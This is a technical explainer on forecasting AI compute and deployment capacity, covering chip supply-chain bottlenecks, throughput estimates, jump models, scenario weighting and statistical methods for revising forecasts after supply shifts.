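# Forecasting AI compute and deployment capacity when supply can jump

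## What compute capacity is and why its supply can jump

Training an AI model and running it for users both take a very large amount of arithmetic. Specialised processors called AI chips, or accelerators, do nearly all of this work, with thousands running side by side in a data centre. Compute capacity is the total processing power of the AI chips installed and running in the world, a country or a single company. It limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it, so investors, governments and developers want to know how much there will be in a few years.

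The simplest forecasting method is trend extrapolation, which assumes that growth will continue at the rate of past years. It works as long as the causes of that growth persist. AI compute is hard to forecast this way because its growth depends on a few inputs that very few companies make, and the supply of any one of them can change within months. How to project capacity, and what to do with the old forecast after a surprise, depends partly on what the forecaster is counting and where in the supply chain the surprise occurred.

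### Units: chips, gigawatts, stock and flow

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a plain count to mean much, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, released the H100 in 2022. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the guide to a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. On this scale, an Amazon Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100, and an old Google TPU v3 about a sixteenth. The unit leaves out memory, which often limits a running model more than arithmetic does.

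Companies also state capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a million chips need about a gigawatt before cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the compute per gigawatt rises over time. OpenAI disclosed capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into about 103,000 and 1.7 million H100e. That is roughly half a million H100e per gigawatt at the first date and 0.9 million at the second, so a forecast in gigawatts understates the growth of compute unless the forecaster accounts for the improvement in chips. The conversion is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million H100e for the later figure.

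The stock is all the compute capacity in existence, and the flow is what the industry adds in a quarter or a year. When growth is fast, recent additions make up much of the stock, so a change in the flow quickly affects the stock. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute in existence at the end of that year had been added during it.

Chip sales are easier to estimate than running capacity, which lags behind them. By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two. The evidence on the lag is thin. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said installation took about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" late that year,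 but the full lag could be longer because Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company has received anything. A shorter lag can also make running capacity jump without any extra chips. Cutting it from two quarters to one would have raised running capacity at the end of 2025 by a third.

Some apparent jumps in supply are only changes in the estimates. In January 2026 You and colleagues revised their assumptions about which versions of its TPU chips Google had been buying and about its supplier's margins. The estimated number of chips rose by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%. A forecaster who compared the old series with the new one would have mistaken the revision for a surge in supply.

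### The supply chain, from wafer to finance

Making an AI chip starts with printing its logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, on a silicon wafer. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own dies, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced wafer capacity at about 90%. TSMC depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

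The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the die to its memory on a common base. Virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips that can feed data to the die very fast. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. HBM is the most expensive part of the package, and Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

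A chip needs all of these inputs, so the one in shortest supply, the bottleneck, sets total output. One way to find the bottleneck is to measure how much of each input the AI industry already uses. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers named above used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Extra wafers would have done little for AI that year, because plenty could already be diverted from phones and laptops, but there was hardly any packaging or memory left to combine with them.

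Within months the limiting inputs had changed. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and the main chip designers all moved to N3, its newest widely used process, at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published in March 2026 by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, described packaging as easing and named N3 wafers and memory as the binding limits. It forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with the 12% for 2025, which also covers several older processes and leaves out the processors and network chips that surround an AI chip, but AI's share is clearly rising. A forecaster who had modelled only packaging would have missed the shift to wafers and memory.

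Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how much each layer of the supply chain depends on a few suppliers, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography for the most advanced chips scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, HBM 4,174 and cloud computing 1,410. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which is about two and a half for HBM and seven for cloud.

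Akimitsu argues that the danger in such a layer is losing an input, not paying more for it, because each input makes up a small share of the final cost. The argument mostly holds even for memory, which accounts for a large share of component spending. You et al. estimate that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make and that the version in its large server racks sells for $33,000 or more. If memory is some 60% of the production cost, a doubling of its price adds around $4,000. Buyers who already cannot get enough chips would probably pay that, but they cannot buy memory that has not been made.

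Finished chips go into servers. Nvidia's most common format since 2025 is a rack of 72 chips that costs roughly $3 million, mostly for the chips. The racks need a building with cooling and a power connection, and they stay in a warehouse until they have one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, according to an article in The Information that calls capital the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses the developer Anthropic as its test case, instead concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading companies.

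The delays along this chain range from weeks to years. Inside the factories they are short: packaging begins about eight weeks before a chip ships, and the logic die comes some 10 to 16 weeks before, depending on the estimate. The lead time for new capacity, from the decision to the first use, is much longer. Epoch AI estimated it in 2025 for successive scales of investment by a single developer:

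| What the developer must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

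Long lead times help forecasters because much of the next two years' capacity is already under construction. But these lead times are only typical, and a determined builder can beat them. In Memphis, xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus site, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

### From chips to services

Deployment capacity is the amount of AI work that the available compute can serve. The usual measure is tokens per second, a token being a word or a piece of one. Four quantities give a first estimate:

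tokens per second = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation ÷ operations per token

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve in practice. Memory sets a second limit, because a chip must fetch the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed) and the text so far before it can compute anything:

tokens per second = number of chips × memory bandwidth per chip × share of bandwidth achieved ÷ bytes moved per token

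The lower of the two results is the capacity.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading them for one pass through the model takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each pass produces one token for every user in the batch, so the reading time per token falls as the batch grows. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, a batch of *B* users needs 1.5 × *B* milliseconds of computation and 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds of memory traffic. The two can overlap, so the longer one sets the total time. With 100 users, memory is the limit and the rack delivers about 109,000 tokens per second. At 869 users, the two times are equal and output reaches about 667,000 tokens per second. Larger batches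 don't increase output further because computation becomes the limit.

Real racks fall short of this. Epoch AI used 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the hardware reached about 65% of its peak arithmetic and 30% of its peak bandwidth, so it cut the estimate for a full rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough Blackwell racks to make up around 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's method implies that all of them together could yield 20 billion tokens per second for these short requests, but only a fortieth of that, 500 million, for requests of 128,000 tokens. Both figures are upper limits for that hardware because they assume that every rack is running and serving users, whereas OpenAI spent about half of its compute in 2025 on research and training.

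Deployment capacity can therefore rise without new chips. Speculative decoding, for example, raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the limit. It uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead, and the large model then checks the guesses in a single pass. Replacing the model with a smaller one also raises output, because the operations per token fall roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) if they use frontier models, and billions if they use efficient open ones.

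Heavier outputs, by contrast, reduce the number of requests that a given amount of compute can serve. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) models AI video services up to 2030 under a scenario in which clips become longer and sharper. The fleet of chips grows 44-fold but serves only 13 times as many videos, even with better hardware and software. Forecasting services therefore also requires forecasting the compute used per output, which can change faster than the supply of compute.

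### One pool, many buyers

All the large developers draw on the same wafers, packaging lines and memory. A shortage of any one of these holds back Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together, along with everyone who rents their chips. It also pushes the errors in forecasts for separate companies in the same direction, so they cancel much less than independent errors would when the forecasts are added up.

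Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years because it lacked the cleanroom space to install more machines. During that time, a customer could get more N3 wafers only if another gave some up, and phone makers were the most likely to do so. Moving 5% of phone makers' N3 wafers to AI would allow about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and moving 25% would allow about 700,000 more, provided that memory and packaging were also available.

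Memory production is harder to shift to AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and by early 2026 ordinary memory had become about as profitable, so makers had less reason to switch to HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand. But that 80% is measured in bits of ordinary memory. Because HBM needs more wafer area per bit, the same wafers would yield closer to a quarter of HBM demand.

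Here, reallocation means a transfer of compute from one AI developer to another, which leaves the world's total capacity unchanged. Moving wafers from phones to AI doesn't count, because it raises the total. Reallocation can still greatly change the capacity of the companies involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, so a leading developer can bid for a lot of capacity that others use.

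### Where jumps come from

Sudden changes in supply have six main sources:

- A new chip generation raises the computing power of each unit: Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026 but doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.
- A new factory or site adds a large block of capacity within a short time, as Colossus did.
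- Reallocation moves existing capacity to another user, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, some 300,000 H100e.
- A change in law or export rules can close a market or open one, as in April 2025, when new United States controls blocked AMD's chip for China and led to an $800 million charge.
- A software gain such as speculative decoding raises deployment capacity and leaves compute capacity where it was.
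- A change in finance alters how much buyers can order, as when expectations for Google's capital spending in 2026 roughly doubled.

Most of these causes can also reduce or delay supply. A site can open late, a lender can withdraw, and a government can ban a chip that is already in the warehouse. Export rules can hold back finished products for a long time. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock, probably meant for Chinese customers once the United States allowed the sale.

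### Three kinds of shift

What a jump means for later years depends on whether it lasts. A temporary shock is a deviation after which the series returns to its old path. A level shift is a lasting one-off move up or down, after which the old growth rate resumes. A slope change alters the growth rate itself. Take an invented capacity, in millions of H100e, that has doubled every year and then comes in at 30 in the third year, when the trend pointed to 40:

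| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old path | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Temporary shock | 10 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 160 |
| Level shift | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Slope change (growth falls to 1.5× a year) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 68 |

The three cases are identical in year 3, but by year 5 the highest is more than twice the lowest. An upward surprise creates the same problem. A reading of 50 in year 3 could lead to 160, 200 or about 310 in year 5, depending on whether the extra capacity was a temporary gain, a lasting step up or the start of faster growth. A forecaster can't tell which from the reading alone, so revising the forecast immediately requires other information, such as what caused the surprise.

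A supply shock can be temporary for the flow but lasting for the stock. Suppose that factories add 10 units every quarter, manage only 6 in one quarter and then return to 10. The flow recovers immediately, but the stock stays 4 units below its old path until the factories make up the loss. Something like this may have happened with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market shrank from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the next, then recovered to $7.9 billion a quarter later and reached $11.2 billion by the end of 2025, though it trusts its annual totals more than its figures for any single quarter. If the memory shortfall prevented any AI chips from being made, they were missing from the stock until later production made up for them.

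## Models for projecting capacity that may jump

Even before a jump has happened, a forecaster can estimate how far ordinary growth may stray from its trend and how much a rare large change would add. Forecasters usually start with a model that has no jumps.

### Random walk with drift

Growth by a constant factor becomes a straight line in logarithms. If *y* is the natural logarithm of capacity, the random walk with drift assumes that

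*y* next year = *y* this year + μ + *n*

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Growth by a factor of 2.5 a year means μ = ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied this model to the falling costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. The more traditional method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats each year's distance from it as noise that doesn't affect the next year. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so if capacity ends this year 20% above the forecast, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%, even if the estimated drift doesn't change.

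The size of the forecast error follows from the model. Suppose the forecaster averages *m* past yearly changes to estimate the drift, and projects it τ years ahead. Two things can then go wrong:

- New shocks arrive. The sum of τ independent shocks, each with variance σ², has variance τσ².
- The estimated drift is off. An average of *m* changes has variance σ²/*m*, and projecting it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ², which gives τ²σ²/*m*.

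One error comes from future shocks and the other from past ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when τ = *m*, so with five years of data, not knowing the growth rate exactly adds as much uncertainty to a five-year forecast as all the future shocks combined.

The table assumes growth of 2.5 times a year, *m* = 5 and σ = 0.3. This σ is between Farmer and Lafond's estimates for the cost of transistors (0.24) and of DRAM, ordinary computer memory (0.38). Because the forecaster must estimate σ from the same five changes, the last column replaces the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails.

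| Horizon | Median growth | τ + τ²/*m* | 90% range, σ known | 90% range, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5× | 1.2 | 1.5–4.3× | 1.2–5.0× |
| 2 years | 6.25× | 2.8 | 2.7–14× | 2.1–18× |
| 5 years | 98× | 10 | 21–465× | 13–740× |

Even these ranges may be too narrow. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the technologies that improved fastest were also the most volatile. At a drift of 0.92, their two fitted curves imply a σ of about 0.5 or 0.7, though the curves describe costs, and only DNA sequencing improved nearly that fast. Shocks also tended to continue in the same direction the next year. The degree of persistence that best matched the actual forecast errors would raise the five-year variance here by roughly 60%. Capacity probably behaves similarly, since a packaging line that opens early keeps producing.

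### Adding jumps

Farmer and Lafond also simulated shocks with fatter tails, and found that they enlarged the errors mainly at short horizons. Rare large shocks deserve a term of their own there. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, supplied the standard form for share prices. The price moves a little all the time, and occasionally, at random moments, important news multiplies it by a random factor. In yearly steps for capacity, this becomes

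*y* next year = *y* this year + μ + *n* + *J*

where *J* is zero in most years and equals the logarithm of the jump factor in a year with a jump. A jump of this kind is a level shift, whereas a slope change would need a new μ.

Raising σ doesn't have the same effect as adding jumps, because it makes every year somewhat more uncertain in both directions, whereas jumps leave most years calm and move a few far from the trend. Merton pointed out that traders who sell options without allowing for jumps seem to earn extra profits in quiet periods and then suffer large losses, and that no finite variance in the usual pricing formula would have protected them. A compute forecaster who leaves out jumps will likewise look accurate in most years and then make large errors when a jump occurs.

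Suppose capacity grows 2.5 times in an ordinary year, and each year has a 20% chance of an extra factor of 1.5. Leaving out the ordinary noise, there are three possible outcomes after two years:

| Jumps | Growth over two years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5² = 6.25× | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| One | 6.25 × 1.5 = 9.4× | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Two | 6.25 × 1.5² = 14.1× | 0.2² = 0.04 |

The median is 6.25 and the mean about 7.6.

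The 2.5 must be the growth factor for a year without a jump. A growth rate fitted to past data already includes any jumps in those data, so adding jumps to it would count them twice. Merton's equation subtracts the expected contribution of jumps from the drift for this reason. In the example, mean annual growth including jumps is a factor of 2.5 × 1.1 = 2.75, and a forecaster who had measured 2.75 would have to lower it to 2.5 before adding jumps.

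Downward jumps can be modeled the same way. Including a further 10% chance each year that capacity is multiplied by two-thirds leaves the median at 6.25 and lowers the mean to 7.1. Because capacity is a stock, even these moderate factors imply large changes in the amount added each year. A stock of 10 normally grows to 25 by adding 15. Reaching 37.5 instead requires adding 27.5, or 83% more than usual, while ending at 16.7 means adding only 6.7, or 56% less.

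### Mean or median

In the example, the median through the third year is the same as it would be if jumps were impossible. In the fourth year, when the chance of no jump has fallen to 41%, the median is 59 instead of the 39 it would be without jumps. Ordinary noise smooths out this sudden change. With σ = 0.3 and a known drift, the two-year median becomes about 7.3 and the mean 8.3.

For a single total, such as world capacity in 2028, a planner should report the median and a range. The mean depends heavily on the tail and may not be a possible outcome. In the example without noise, the mean is growth of 7.6 times, which never occurs. Farmer and Lafond also forecast the median, partly because it requires no estimate of the variance. When σ is estimated from a short record, the tails of the *t* distribution are fat enough to make expected capacity infinite.

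The mean, if the model gives a finite one, is the right number for sums and budgets. The expected electricity use of ten sites is the sum of their means, but the median of the total usually isn't the sum of the medians. Some decisions need a higher or lower percentile than the median. If a unit of shortfall costs three times as much as a unit of idle capacity, building to the 75th percentile, which is 9.4 in the example, is cheapest on average.

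### The bottleneck rule

So far capacity has been a single series. To include the bottleneck, a model can measure each input by the finished capacity it could support and take the smallest:

output = minimum of (packaging, memory, power, …)

With packaging at 100, memory at 110 and power at 130, packaging limits output to 100. Doubling packaging raises output by 10%, to 110, where memory becomes the limit. Cuts have a larger effect. A 20% loss of packaging lowers output by 20%, and a 20% loss of memory lowers it by 12%, although memory wasn't the bottleneck before the loss.

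*Supply Capacity Model* (2026), an automated analysis of world compute to 2040, applies the rule to chips, power, data centres and capital spending. Halving chip shipments in every year cuts compute in 2040 to about 0.55 times its base value, while doubling them raises it to only about 1.5 times that value. Doubling power does not increase compute. Nearly a fifth of the model's assumptions are rough placeholders, so its responses to changed inputs are more useful than its totals.

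The inputs a model should include depend on what it forecasts. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also considered training data and unavoidable delays in computation, because its subject was the growth of AI training, but neither limits the number of chips in the world. Some limits also depend on price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives the example of logic wafers, which AI chip designers could win from other buyers by paying more. For such an input, a model should let the supply available to AI rise with the price AI companies will pay.

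### Why inputs must be drawn together

Forecasters usually handle several uncertain inputs by simulation. They draw a value for each, take the minimum and repeat this thousands of times. The result depends strongly on whether the inputs move together. Suppose packaging, memory and power each have an equal chance of being 80 or 120. If they are independent, all three are high only one time in eight, so output is 80 the rest of the time and averages 85. If they always move together, output is 120 half the time and averages 100. Drawing them independently when they move together would therefore put the average too low and make an output of 120 look four times less likely than it is. Taking the minimum of the three averages without simulating gives 100, which is too high if the inputs are independent.

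AI's inputs are strongly linked on both the supply and the demand side. Akimitsu reports that Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic manufacturing. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, so an earthquake or a blockade could cut both at once. Strong demand also strains all the inputs together. Thubron, in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*, cites reports of tight supply across equipment suppliers, power, chipmaking and packaging.

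A joint simulation builds in these links:

1. Draw the common causes, such as the strength of AI demand, the supply of finance, export rules and any disruption in Taiwan.
2. Given those, draw the growth and jumps of each input.
3. Take the minimum in each quarter, and carry over unused inputs that will keep, such as memory stacks.
4. Add the output to the stock and remove retired chips.
5. Repeat many times and read off the percentiles.

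Sampling uncertain parameters independently is sometimes reasonable. Epoch AI did this to estimate how much of each component the AI chip designers used in 2025, drawing every uncertain parameter separately, including wafer prices, manufacturing yields and production delays. Errors in measuring past yields and prices may well be unrelated, but the future supplies of packaging and memory are much less likely to be independent of each other.

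### One total for all developers

Separate forecasts for each developer may also add up to more than the world's total capacity. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's stock triples. Within five years they hold about 80%. If both trends continued for a sixth year, the developers' share would reach 112%, so at least one trend has to change before then.

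A subtler error is counting the same chips twice when they are reallocated. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from its owner, xAI, a forecast for Anthropic alone would have risen. Unless the forecast for xAI fell by the same amount, the sum of the two would have been too high. Forecasters make the same error when they count rented chips for both the cloud company that owns them and the developer that uses them.

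The remedy is to forecast the total first and then divide it. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year to the end of 2027, with packaging and memory limiting chip production. He listed owners and users separately and projected that the leading company's share of use would grow 1.5 times a year. Multiplying the two factors gives that company growth of about 3.4 times a year. Separating them also makes the limit on share growth clear, since a 20% share growing 1.5 times a year would pass 100% in four years. In a simulation, each run should draw the total and then a set of shares that add up to one.

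Changes in export rules can sharply shift countries' shares of supply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI, before new United States export controls effectively closed that market. The American share of the supply then jumped. In separate forecasts for American and Chinese developers, the American gain and the Chinese loss would have appeared as unrelated surprises.

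### Lead times and the timing of jumps

Most additions to supply take years to prepare, so a constant 20% chance of a jump every year is too simple. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach mass production (Focus Taiwan). TSMC raised its capital spending from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, according to the industry site SemiWiki. On Wei's timetable, a factory started with the 2026 money would add no supply before 2029.

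The factories that will open within the lead time are already known. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) dates the next additions to TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity to the second half of 2027 in Arizona and to 2028 in Kumamoto, Japan. For this period, a forecaster should sample an opening date for each known project rather than simulate new projects. Opening dates can move earlier or later. TSMC had planned the Arizona factory for 2028 but brought it forward after American customers pressed for more chips, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*.

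| Horizon | Ways world capacity can jump up | Ways it can jump down or fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | Faster installation, release of stored chips | Disaster at a supplier, export ban, late power connection |
| 6 months to 2 years | Wafers diverted from phones, new packaging lines, new data centres | Cancelled chip orders, loss of finance |
| 2 to 5 years | New chip and memory factories, new power plants | Factories cancelled today |

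The table leaves out reallocation and software gains, which need almost no lead time. Supply can also fall faster than it rises, because a fire or a ban stops output at once, while a new factory takes years to add any.

In the earlier example, if lead times rule out an upward jump in the first year and the chance of one in the second is 20%, capacity has an 80% chance of growing 6.25-fold over two years and a 20% chance of growing 9.4-fold. Mean growth falls from 7.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

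Economic models often make fast expansion expensive instead of impossible. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, gives ordinary capital an adjustment cost that rises with the square of the pace of expansion. For compute it uses the fourth power and a timescale of two years, so adding capacity much faster than that becomes very costly. This approach suits long-run projections, where enough money can bring a project forward. Over the next few quarters a hard limit is more realistic, because only factories that have already been built can supply output, whatever the price.

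### Scenarios and triggers

Jump models treat each year as a fresh draw, but some causes last. A loss of confidence among investors could slow growth for several years in a row. Forecasters deal with this by writing a few scenarios, each with its own distribution, and weighting them:

P(capacity below *x*) = *w*₁ × P₁(*x*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*x*) + …

The scenarios must not overlap, and their weights must add up to one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggests causes to build the scenarios around: changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that does much of the research itself.

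Suppose we give 25% weight to capacity growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, 55% to a factor of 2.5 and 20% to a factor of 3.2. After two years, capacity in the fastest scenario is about three times as high as in the slowest (10.2 times the starting level against 3.2). After five years, it is almost 18 times as high (336 against 19), because differences in growth rates compound. The weights therefore matter much more for long forecasts than for short ones.

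Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, weights five scenarios at 25%, 20%, 18%, 25% and 12%. Several have measurable conditions. In one, demand for tokens grows at least 2.5-fold a year and absorbs everything the industry builds. In another, a crash, demand grows less than 1.7-fold a year or the prices of the best models collapse, and new memory factories open in 2027 and 2028 just as demand weakens. The weights are clearly judgements, since the crash's weight rose from 15% to 30% over five rounds of revision, then fell to 25% after outside reviewers objected. Matsuoka also concedes that the 12% scenario, a split of the AI market along geopolitical lines, could occur inside some of the others, which makes the five hard to use in the formula above.

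Triggers limit how much such judgements can drift. A trigger specifies, before the data arrive, a measurement, a threshold and the change in weights that will follow. This makes it harder to dismiss bad news or overreact to a single headline. Matsuoka sets a trigger for a possible slowdown that began in the second quarter of 2026. Under it, earlier forecasts are treated as optimistic limits until two quarters of new data establish the new growth rate. Waiting that long has a drawback, because a stock that triples every year grows by about 70% in two quarters.

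Early indicators can help a forecaster update sooner. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that TSMC's forecast of its 2026 equipment purchases rose to 1.5 times the first estimate in the first quarter and 1.9 times by July. A forecaster could have decided in January that a reading of 1.5 would move ten points of weight from the middle scenario above to the fastest one, which would raise mean growth over five years from 126-fold to 149-fold. The forecast for the next two years should hardly change, because new equipment takes time to start producing chips. The shift in weight should be modest, because TSMC can cancel orders and its suppliers may deliver late.

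### Where the jump probabilities come from

The 20% in the example is made up, but leaving jumps out is also a guess, since it sets their probability to zero. In the two-year example, the mean is 6.9 if the yearly probability of a jump is 10% and 8.3 if it is 30%, against 6.25 without jumps. The median is more sensitive to this probability and rises to 9.4 at 30%, which is another reason to publish a range.

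Past jumps in other technologies can help estimate how likely capacity is to jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 technology trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and found jumps in 20 of them. It counted a jump wherever progress arrived at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Jumps of a century or more that clearly broke with the earlier trend occurred about once per thousand years of each trend. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Total cable bandwidth across the Atlantic, perhaps the closest of these trends to compute capacity, had no jumps between 1956 and 2018.

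*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids that selection by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. Of these, 12 appeared to have a big discontinuity, and the paper's guess is that about four would hold up under closer study. From this it derives a yearly chance of a big discontinuity of roughly 1% for a technology that jumps at some point, and 0.1% for technologies in general.

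These rates apply to far larger jumps than the ones that matter here. At growth of 2.5 times a year, a factor of 1.5 is about five months of progress, while ten years of progress would be a factor of more than 9,000. The historical record justifies giving almost no weight to a thousandfold leap in compute, but it isn't enough to determine whether the yearly chance of a 1.5-fold jump is 5% or 30%. The causes also differ, because much of the risk in compute comes from spending. One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argued that a sudden rise in spending should count separately from a technical breakthrough.

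Sales of chips, memory and servers would be closer comparisons, but the AI record is short. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then settled at growth of about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. One jump in five years of data gives a 90% interval of 1% to 66% for the yearly probability of a jump. Ten jumps in 50 years of data, pooled from similar series, would narrow that to about 11% to 32% if the years were independent. The true uncertainty is wider because the years aren't fully independent: the same booms and shortages affect chips, memory and servers together.

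## Statistical methods for revising a forecast after a shift

Suppose capacity has been growing 2.5 times a year and rises from 100 to 250. On that trend, the next year's reading would be 625, but it is 937.5. Before changing the forecast for the following year, the forecaster has to judge whether the difference is more than ordinary noise and, if so, how long the change will last. Statisticians have methods for both questions, but they developed most of them on longer records than AI compute has.

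### Is the reading unusual?

The residual is the gap between a reading and its forecast, measured in logarithms:

residual = ln(actual) − ln(forecast) = ln(937.5 ÷ 625) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Dividing the residual by σ, the standard deviation of ordinary yearly shocks, shows how unusual it is. With the σ of 0.3 used for the ranges in the previous section, the residual is 1.35 standard deviations, and growth of 3.75 times falls inside the 90% band. The examples below assume a steadier series with σ = 0.15. The residual is then 2.7 standard deviations, and noise alone would produce one at least that large in about one year in 145.

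The threshold for flagging a shift determines how many false alarms to expect. One reading in ten falls outside a 90% band by chance, so five years of quarterly data have an 88% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the chance is 5% for one series but about 35% for eight independent series.

*Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) classifies an unusual reading by its effect on later ones. An additive outlier affects only one reading. A level shift moves all later readings by the same amount. A temporary change fades at a set rate, and Chen and Liu suggest 30% per period. An innovational outlier affects later readings the way an ordinary shock does. In a random walk, ordinary shocks are permanent, so an innovational outlier is the same as a level shift.

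The residuals that follow a surprise of 0.41 in a random walk with drift therefore depend on its type:

| | Year of the surprise | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary shock (additive outlier) | +0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Temporary change, fading 30% a year | +0.41 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Level shift | +0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope change | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.41 |

A slope change isn't on Chen and Liu's list, but their method can find it as a level shift in the growth rates. The first column is the same in every row, which illustrates Chen and Liu's general result that the type of an outlier at the very end of a series cannot be identified from the data.

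For earlier dates, their procedure works as follows:

1. Fit a model and compute its residuals.
2. For every date and type of outlier, estimate the size of the effect and divide it by its standard error.
3. If the largest ratio exceeds a critical value, remove that effect and search again.
4. Refit the model to the cleaned series and repeat until no new outliers appear.
5. Estimate all the effects together, drop any that are now too small, and search once more with the improved model.

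The estimate of σ also needs protection from outliers, because a large outlier inflates it and so becomes harder to detect. One remedy is to estimate σ without the reading being tested.

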